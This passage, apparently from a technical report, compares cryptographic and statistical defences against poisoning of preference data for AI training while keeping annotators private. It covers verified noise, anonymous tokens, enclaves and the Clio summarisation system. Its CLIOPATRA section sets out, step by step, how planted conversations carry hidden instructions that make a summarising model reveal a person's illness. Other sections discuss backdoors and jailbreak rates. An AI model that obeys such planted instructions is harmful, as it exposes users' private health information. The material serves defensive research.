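Under local privacy, devices can prove that they added the required noise. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, adapted a cryptographic form of randomized response for this purpose. With a yes/no label and ε = 1, it can work like this:

1. The device makes a list of 100 slots, puts the annotator's true label in 73 of them and the opposite label in the other 27, shuffles the list and encrypts every slot.
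2. The server opens one slot. A technique called oblivious transfer prevents the device from learning which slot this was and the server from reading the other 99.
3. The device proves that every slot contains A or B, and that the number of As is either 73 or 27, without revealing which.

The label in the opened slot is the annotator's report, and it is true 73% of the time. A device that filled all 100 slots with A would fail the proof. The label the server reads is hidden from the device, so the device can't drop out when the noise has flipped its label. The order of the slots is hidden from the server, so the server can't bias the result either.

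The exchange uses far more data than sending one bit. With the 2,048-bit numbers common in this kind of cryptography, it takes roughly 100 kilobytes per label, which would be acceptable for someone who rates a few answers a day. The data needed grows with the number of possible answers. A list with fewer slots saves data but matches the intended noise less exactly.

Verified noise removes the extra weight that attackers gain by sending raw votes. In the earlier example of a 75% to 25% vote at ε = 0.1, it would raise the share of voters an attacker needs from 2.4% to a third. But Kato and colleagues' method can't stop anyone from putting a false label into the 73 slots, a problem they leave to other research.

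Verifying that each account has added the required noise reduces the damage from copied accounts, but it also makes the attack harder to trace. Without verification, copied accounts that skip the noise can be detected because they agree with each other too often.

A later protocol, *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity in the Local and Shuffle Model*, also aims to check that the input itself is authentic. That may be possible for readings from a certified electricity meter, but not for preference feedback, because nobody can certify another person's opinion.

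### Shuffling

In the shuffle model, devices send lightly randomized labels to an intermediary called the shuffler, which removes identifying details and mixes the labels before passing them to the collector. If the devices encrypt the labels so that only the collector can read them, the shuffler can identify the senders but can't read their labels, and the collector receives the labels without the senders' identities.

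Mixing reduces the noise each device must add. At ε = 3, randomized response reports the true label 95% of the time, which is equivalent to replacing about 9.5% of the labels with coin tosses. About 950 of 10,000 shuffled reports would be coin tosses, and the uncertainty in their total helps hide any one person's vote. By a rough calculation, the collector's view then satisfies ε = 0.3, with a failure allowance of one in a million.

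The lighter noise also helps against poisoning. To get ε = 0.3 without a shuffler, each device would have to add so much noise that a vote sent without it would count as 6.7 ordinary votes. With the lighter noise of ε = 3, such a vote counts as only 1.1. Shuffling removes most of the attacker's advantage without requiring devices to prove that they added noise correctly.

However, shuffling also unlinks labels from annotators, which rules out checks on individual annotators. The shuffler could limit how many labels it accepts from each account, but it can't judge the labels because it can't read them. If the shuffler and the collector share their records, each annotator has only the weak protection of ε = 3. Shuffling also works poorly when the prompt is sent with the label, since the prompt may identify its author.

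### Detecting fake reports under local privacy

*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for finding attackers in the noisy reports themselves, which work best on surveys with many options. In one common scheme, a device sends a string with one bit per option. The bit for the true option is 1 half the time, and at ε = 1 every other bit is 1 about 27% of the time. With 100 options, an honest report contains 27 ones on average, but the number varies.

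Earlier attackers set the bits for the options they wanted to promote, then set random other bits to 1 until each report had exactly the expected number of 1s. This creates a spike at that number. Among 10,000 honest reports, about 900 would have exactly 27 1s. If 500 of the 10,000 were fake, about 1,350 would. The detection method looks for such spikes and then for reports that support the same few options. In most cases it scored about 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fake users a method catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. An earlier method scored about 0.3.

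They also designed an attack that avoids the spike by varying the number of ones as honest devices would. Individual fakes are then very hard to identify, so a second test uses only the totals. If the estimated counts of the popular options add up to more than the number of users, someone has probably inflated them. In almost every setting, this test correctly determined whether an attack had occurred, but it can't show who was responsible.

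Neither method helps much with ordinary preference labels. A yes/no report has no internal pattern, so the search for fake users doesn't apply. The second test can't do much either, because under randomized response the estimates for A and B always add up to the number of users. It could detect an attack only if the estimate for one answer exceeded 100% of users, but an attacker needs little more than 50% to win.

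The same arithmetic limits attempts to repair the result. In their tests, the most useful repair required that no share be negative and that all shares add up to 100%. In a two-way vote, that requirement changes nothing unless an estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 100%. Repairs can also do harm. Liao and colleagues found that a method called LDPRecover made the estimates unusable on some datasets of range queries, even when nobody had attacked. One of their own attacks triggered a detector about as rarely as honest data did.

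### Filtering on the annotator's device

A filter on the annotator's device can read the prompt, the answers and the true label without sending them anywhere. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preference data. They trained a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate a much larger safety model, and each device ran it on its own prompts before training with DPO. When the classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe, the device replaced the preference pair with one in which a standard refusal was preferred over the original answer.

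The experiment used ten clients, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. Some of the harmful examples came from reversing labels in HH-RLHF. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set.

| Training | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 10.8% |
| Unfiltered data | 30.8% |
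| Filter that deletes unsafe pairs | 25.6% |
| Filter that replaces unsafe pairs with refusals | 14.0% |

Replacing unsafe pairs worked much better than deleting them, perhaps because the refusals taught the model how to handle unsafe requests. The filtered model still answered 94.4% of harmless questions that looked dangerous. But the repair was incomplete. On a truthfulness test, the model scored 38.9%, compared with 33.9% after unfiltered training and 45.8% after training on harmless data only. A set of known jailbreak prompts still worked 75% of the time, compared with 84% on the original model.

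FedDetox assumes that clients hold harmful data without realising it. A malicious client could turn off the classifier that filters its data. In principle the server could require a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier had run, but this would take a lot of computation for a classifier of that size, and the client could still invent harmless-looking prompts to go with its false labels. The classifier also checks only whether a prompt is unsafe, so it would let through a false preference for longer answers or for one company's product.

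### The designs compared

BREA, the two-server design, SHARE, ByITFL and PriRoAgg assume that servers follow the protocol, though the servers may try to learn about the data. Kato and colleagues designed verified noise to work even if the server cheats. The percentages for ByITFL and PriRoAgg depend on the settings described above.

| Design | What it reveals | Whom one must trust | Malicious share tolerated | Main cost | Tested on preference data |
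|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Distances between updates; sum of those chosen | Clients, not to pool more than T shares | Under half; 30% in the test | A full-size share for every other client | No |
| Two servers | Distances to one server, the sum to the other | The servers, not to collude | Under half | Up to twice the upload | No |
| SHARE | Group averages | The server, not to plant clients | About half, divided by the group size | Weaker privacy in small groups | No |
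| ByITFL | The weighted average | Whoever chose the server's dataset | 12% in the example | Traffic that can grow with the cube of the number of clients | No |
| PriRoAgg | Totals; who broke the protocol | Clients, not to pool more than T shares | Up to 30% in tests | 1.5 to 10 times the upload, plus proofs | No |
| EIFFeL, RoFL | The sum; who failed the check | Whoever sets the size limit | No protection against well-formed lies | Proofs for every update | No |
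| Verified noise | Noisy labels, linked to accounts | Nobody beyond the cryptography | Each lie counts as one ordinary vote | About 100 kilobytes per label | No |
| Shuffling | Noisy labels, unlinked | The shuffler, not to collude with the collector | A raw vote counts as 1.1 at ε = 3 | An independent intermediary | No |
| Tests for fake reports | Noisy reports | Nobody | Little protection for yes/no labels | Very little | No |
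| FedDetox | Each client's update | Clients, to run the filter | None who turn it off | A small classifier on each device | Yes |

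## Designs that limit or trace contributors without naming them

A collector can judge whether an annotator is sincere, and limit the damage from false labels, without knowing the annotator's name. Judging sincerity requires several labels from the same person, and limiting damage requires knowing when someone has sent too many. The least revealing designs show only that a label is within its sender's quota, while the most revealing ones group all of a person's labels under a code and let someone other than the collector look up the name.

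### Tokens that cap labels without linking them

Privacy Pass is an internet protocol that limits how often each person can do something but doesn't record who did it. A person collects tokens under their real account and redeems them anonymously later. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the steps. In an example that applies these steps to limiting preference labels and uses very small numbers, the issuer's public key consists of the number 33 and the exponent 3.

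1. Ana's device picks a random token number, 13, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 13 by 2³ to get 104, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 5.
2. The issuer checks that Ana's account still has some of its quota left, signs 5 with its secret key and returns 14.
3. The device divides 14 by the blinding number and gets 7, which is a valid signature on 13. Anyone can check this, because 7³ is 343 and leaves a remainder of 13.
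4. Later, the device sends a label with the pair (13, 7). The collector checks the signature and looks for 13 in its list of spent tokens. If 13 is not there, the collector accepts the label and adds 13 to the list.

The issuer saw 5 and 14, and the collector saw 13 and 7. Another person's token could also have reached the issuer as 5 with a different blinding number, so the numbers do not connect Ana's account to her label even if the issuer and the collector share their records. Real keys have about 600 digits.

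Privacy Pass is widely used for web access. Mozilla (2026) lists Apple's private cloud computing, Chrome's address protection and the search engine Kagi among its users. Timing can still identify people, however. *Scrappy* (2023) points out that someone who compares when tokens were issued and spent may be able to match them, so Ana's device should collect its tokens well before it needs them.

A cap does not expose the bad annotator in the earlier calculation, who reversed 30 labels out of 100. It may even encourage that person to reverse more. The 70 honest labels helped hide the false ones, but an attacker whose labels nobody can link has no need to hide them and can reverse all 100.

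### One credential for many labels

Single-use tokens take about half a kilobyte each to issue, and nobody can cancel one person's unspent tokens. Newer designs give each person one credential that works a fixed number of times. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe the general form. With each label, the device sends a tag:

tag = F(time window, counter, secret key)

F's outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same output. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the key belongs to a valid credential and that the counter is below the limit, say 100. An annotator who uses counters 0 to 99 produces 100 tags that nobody can connect. For a 101st label, the device has to reuse a counter. This repeats an earlier tag, so the collector rejects the label without learning who sent it.

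*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026) specifies ARC, a version of Privacy Pass that ties each tag to a context the collector chooses. A collector of preferences could make every pair of answers its own context with a limit of one, so that nobody votes twice on the same pair. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of a fast type. Checking each use took longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds compared with 0.06 for the single-use tokens.

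Under ARC, the issuer and the collector must be the same organisation, because checking a tag requires the issuer's secret key. This doesn't weaken privacy, since even the issuer can't link the tags. An earlier rate-limited version of Privacy Pass was more fragile because, according to slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, its privacy depended on three separate parties not colluding. ARC was still a draft in March 2026.

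Among the older uses of these designs, surveys are the most similar to preference collection. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) proposes limiting how many records each anonymous contributor can send. It compares this approach with Anonize, a system that lets each member of a chosen group answer a survey once.

### Who counts as one person

A cap per credential is only as effective as the check at registration, because an attacker with ten credentials has ten quotas. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns that often used networks of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

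Mozilla's proposed system, PACT, which is still a sketch, would tie credentials to something that is hard to get in bulk. A website where someone has a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing could vouch for them to other sites. The receiving site would learn that one of the vouchers it trusts has approved the visitor, but not which one. It would therefore have to give every newcomer the same starting access, which Mozilla concedes must be set at the level of the weakest voucher. For example, if a feedback collector accepted both passports and phone numbers, a Sybil attacker would buy phone numbers.

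Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a stricter check. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential:

1. The person enrols by showing something that has an offline component, such as a passport or tax number. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before.
2. To join a service, the person's device proves that it holds a valid credential which nobody has yet used there. The proof reveals neither the credential nor the name.
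3. The service knows the person under a pseudonym that is specific to that service. It can refuse a second sign-up and keep out someone it has banned.
4. The credential expires, or the issuer checks from time to time that the original holder still has it.

The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and two services can't connect their pseudonyms for the same person, even if everyone colludes.

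Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can shut someone out of the internet. However, each person could then get a credential from every issuer and open more accounts. If Arena accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, an attacker who needed the 450 accounts estimated earlier would have to find at least 90 cooperating people, which is much harder than buying the accounts.

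People can be paid to hand over their credentials, as the trade in data workers' accounts shows. If a service lets people use their credentials without limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which real people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Regular rechecks shorten the time a rented credential works, but its owner can return to pass them.

### Hidden scores and blocklists

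A credential can also carry a score that its holder can't change. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, one of the designs Cloudflare describes, the person's device proves that the score is high enough when they present the credential, and the server returns a fresh credential with points added or removed. The server never learns the score, so it can't use it to recognise the person next time.

This could restore the disagreement count without linking any labels. Suppose a credential covers 100 labels and starts with 40 points. The collector removes a point for each label that goes against the majority, and to renew the credential, the annotator must prove that some points are left. The odds are the same as for a cutoff of 40 on clean, linked labels, so the bad annotator would fail to renew about half the time and honest annotators would rarely fail.

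The result is still less useful than a linked history. The bad annotator can't continue, but their 100 labels stay in the dataset because nobody knows which ones they were. For the same reason, nobody can review an excluded person's labels to see whether they reflect a sincere but unusual view. The score also measures only what the collector decided in advance to penalise. If the collector later suspects a bias toward long answers, it can't check each annotator's old labels for it.

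Timing is also a practical problem, because the server has to set the penalty when the label arrives, but the majority view may not be clear until weeks later. In *zk-promises*, by Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, each anonymous post gives moderators a way to penalize the user later. The user's own device must apply any penalty and prove that it has done so before the user can continue.

Blocklists are an older approach, designed for anonymous visitors to websites. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) compares three of them:

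- In BLAC, each visit leaves a ticket computed from the visitor's secret key. A site that objects to a visit puts its ticket on a list. On every later visit, the device proves that its key did not produce any ticket on the list.
- In PEREA, the device proves only that its most recent tickets are not listed. This is faster, but the site must spot an offence before the offender has made too many further visits. One variant gives offences different weights.
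- In Nymble, outside authorities help the site recognise a banned visitor for the rest of a fixed period. Akama and colleagues warn that these authorities could identify everyone if they colluded with the site.

BLAC's proofs take longer as the blocklist grows. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) aims to reduce this work and to let several sites share a list without linking anyone's identities. According to *ShadowBlock* (2025), however, removing a single entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all remaining users to produce new proofs. Some designers leave blocklists out. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) states that its design supports neither deny lists nor audits of behaviour.

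Blocklists suit offences that a moderator can recognise from a single post, such as spam. A dissenting label is not an offence, and a plain blocklist that treated it as one would ban nearly everyone, because nearly all honest annotators produce some. Only blocklists that add up small penalties suit preference data, and these amount to a hidden score.

### Detection inside secure hardware

A machine could also process the linked labels without revealing them to the people who run it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from all other software on the computer, encrypts the program's memory and produces evidence of exactly which program is running. Annotators could encrypt their labels and account codes so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave could then count disagreements, check known-answer questions and compare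 accounts, and send the collector only a list of labels to discard.

All the tests for linked labels would keep their full statistical power, so the bad annotator would again stand out by 3.5 standard deviations. The privacy protection depends first on the hardware, so annotators have to trust the chip's maker. Someone competent also has to confirm that the program does only what the collector promised.

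Akama and colleagues explain that encryption alone is not enough, because the computer's operator can watch which parts of memory the program uses. If the program looked up each annotator's running total in a table, the operator could see it return to the same place and conclude that two labels came from the same person, without reading either. Their system, STAR, avoids memory accesses that depend on secrets. It limits rates by enforcing quotas in an enclave, and handles about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core, with 192 bytes of traffic per request. Its guarantees do not cover physical attacks or flaws in the chip. It relies on a separate identity check to keep out Sybil accounts, and it does not look for poisoning.

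A detection enclave would also need to limit what its output reveals. If it returned a precise reliability weight for each annotator, such as 0.7312, all labels with that weight would probably come from the same person, so the weights would act as pseudonyms. Returning only "keep" or "discard" would reveal less, but if the enclave discarded all of one person's labels and no others, the collector would have that person's complete labeling history. Training the reward model inside the enclave would avoid this, but it would require checking and trusting a larger program.

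### Pseudonyms with the key held elsewhere

The simplest way to restore every test is to give each annotator a stable code and leave the list of names with another organisation, such as a labelling firm. The model developer sees only the codes. If the feedback under one code looks suspicious, the developer asks the firm to stop sending work to that annotator.

A system for connected cars divides this knowledge further. Cars broadcast safety messages under changing pseudonyms, and the authorities must be able to exclude a car that sends false ones. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the procedure:

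1. The investigating authority sends the suspicious pseudonym to the authority that issued it and receives a hash of the original request.
2. It passes this hash to the registration authority, which finds the car's enrolment certificate and blocks it without revealing it.
3. Two further authorities each supply a secret number. With both, the investigator can publish a notice that lets other cars recognise the excluded car's pseudonyms.

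No single authority can do all this. Dividing authority in the same way would let a collector exclude an annotator and delete their labels without anyone revealing their name.

Commercial AI services have begun to divide custody of data in a related way. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a misuse-detection system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. One reason Anthropic gives for monitoring is that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect unless someone can watch for abnormal behaviour. The same is true of stolen annotator accounts. If an annotator's labels are linked, a reviewer may be able to spot a sudden change in taste or working hours that can't be seen in unlinked labels.

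The history that exposes an attacker can also identify an honest annotator. Suppose 1,000 annotators with the same tastes as in the earlier example label the same pairs, and a colleague knows 20 of Ana's choices. Any other annotator would match all 20 with a probability of 0.625²⁰, about one in 12,000. So there is a 92% chance that only Ana's code fits, in which case the colleague can read all her other choices. If annotators work on different pairs, knowing a few of the prompts she saw may be enough to identify her.

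Noise gives less protection here than one might expect. At ε = 1 per label, someone who knows 100 of Ana's true choices would expect about 73 of them to match the reports under her code and 56 to match a stranger's. That gap is 3.5 standard deviations, as large as the one that exposes the bad annotator without noise. Changing everyone's code after 100 labels would limit what a successful match reveals, but it would leave a collector with far fewer than the roughly 590 noisy labels per person needed to find the bad annotator. European law may still treat labels under a code as personal data.

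### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Sometimes a developer first notices poisoning in the behaviour of the finished model. A developer who knows the trigger can search for prompts that contain it and delete their labels. If each label carries a code for its contributor, the developer can also delete the attacker's other labels.

When the developer knows the bad behaviour but can't recognise the poisoned records, it can retrain without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Suppose one of 143 annotators planted a backdoor with 220 of 44,000 labels. If each annotator's labels are linked, the developer can leave out half of the annotators, retrain, and learn which half contains the attacker. About eight rounds of halving would find the person. If the labels are unlinked, a random half of the data contains about 110 poisoned labels out of 22,000, which is still 0.5%, so the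 backdoor probably survives in both halves and the developer can't narrow the search. The linked search is also harder with several attackers, and each round requires another training run.

A company can delete a contributor's labels and block their code without knowing their name, but it might want the name for legal action or to warn other collectors. Holders of an anonymous credential can identify themselves, or a trusted judge can help the issuer identify them. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) proposes an alternative, a program on a blockchain that leaves a public record each time someone uses it to reveal an identity. The record would not prevent abuse, but it would make secret searches harder.

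Naming someone should require much stronger evidence than ignoring their labels. Among 90,000 honest annotators with 100 labels each, about 60 would reach 40 disagreements by chance. Dropping their labels would do them little harm, but revealing their names and opinions could do a lot. The person named may also be the victim of a stolen account.

Some cryptographic schemes expose a person's past activity when they ban that person. *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge (Extended Version)* (2023) criticises one such scheme, which bans a member by publishing a value that links everything the member ever signed. This is a defect for ordinary moderation, but a collector cleaning up a poisoned dataset needs that link to remove the attacker's old labels. The collector would therefore have to choose between removing those labels and protecting the privacy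 of people it bans by mistake.

### Looking for coordination in summaries

A collector can also look for attacks by groups without examining anyone's history. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then removes descriptions that contain private information.

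Clio has detected networks of coordinated accounts whose individual conversations looked harmless. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, a different group of accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexual role-play. Anthropic's staff investigated and removed both networks.

When Anthropic uses Clio to find abusers, however, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A minimum size that protects a person with a rare problem would also hide a small attack. These changes make this version of Clio much less private than the one that produces public statistics.

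A system like Clio, applied to rated conversations, could reveal that hundreds of accounts praise the same product or use the same strange phrase. It would miss a single bad annotator who reversed 30 labels, because those labels need not share a topic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour.

Fake conversations can also turn such a system against its users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried to learn a person's illness from the summaries, knowing only the person's age, sex and one symptom. Suppose the system discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations. The attack then works as follows:

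1. The attacker submits 49 conversations that mention the same age, sex and symptom.
2. If the system groups them with the real conversation, the group reaches 50 and survives. Otherwise the system discards it.
3. The fake conversations contain hidden instructions that tell the summarising model to state the illness.
4. The attacker searches the published summaries for the known details and reads off the illness.

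To test an attack on Clio, Annamalai and colleagues ran a local copy on 1,000 real conversations, plus invented medical ones that served as targets. When Claude models wrote the summaries, the best version of the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. A more cautious version produced a guess for only 17% of targets, but every guess was right. With an open model from the Qwen family, the cautious version produced a guess for 65% of targets and was almost always right.

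Larger datasets offered some protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed under Claude fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. The model that checks for privacy violations approved all 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the best possible score. A similar system with differential privacy offered more protection. At ε = 25, only 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right with Claude models, though that privacy budget is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

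These tests were not run on Anthropic's live system. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted noted that Clio might be safe in practice because Anthropic was not sharing its output publicly. That has since changed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies using Clio, and the company published summaries from it. Anthropic's outside auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider people who both plant conversations and read the results.

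Poisoners can use fake contributors to weaken other people's privacy, as well as use privacy protections to avoid detection. A rule that releases information only about groups of 50 works as intended only if the other 49 are real. Limiting accounts per person would help with this too, if the system counted people instead of conversations.

### Four kinds of attacker

The table compares how the designs handle the bad annotator from the worked example and three ways of getting around a limit on accounts. None of the tests of these designs used preference labels.

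| Design | One bad annotator | Sybil accounts | Rented or stolen credential | Real people acting together | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limited tokens | Capped, not detected | Stopped only by the check at registration | Gives the attacker a full quota | Not detected | Privacy Pass deployed for web access; ARC in draft |
| Personhood credentials | Detectable from the history at one service | One account per person and issuer | Works until the next recheck | Every member passes | Proposal |
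| Hidden scores | Stopped about half the time, but the labels remain | Each account can stay under the limit | Comes with the owner's good score | Each member can stay under the limit | Prototypes for online moderation |
| Secure hardware | 3.5 standard deviations | Copied accounts detectable | A change of habits may show | Partly detectable | Prototype for quotas only |
| Pseudonyms with divided custody | 3.5 standard deviations | Copied accounts detectable | A change of habits may show | Partly detectable | Designed for vehicles |
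| Clio-style summaries | Not detected | Detectable if the prompts are alike | Not detected | Detectable if the prompts are alike | In use against misuse |

Real people acting together are the hardest to catch, even with complete histories. If the members of a group agree in advance on their answers to 30 of 100 shared questions and answer the rest honestly, two members will give the same answer about 74 times, compared with 62.5 for two unconnected people. That is a difference of 2.3 standard deviations, and among 1,000 annotators, about 5,000 honest pairs would agree that often by chance. A group of ten still leaves a pattern, because all 45 pairs of its members agree unusually often. But a patients' organisation whose members sincerely object to the same kind of medical answer would produce the same pattern.
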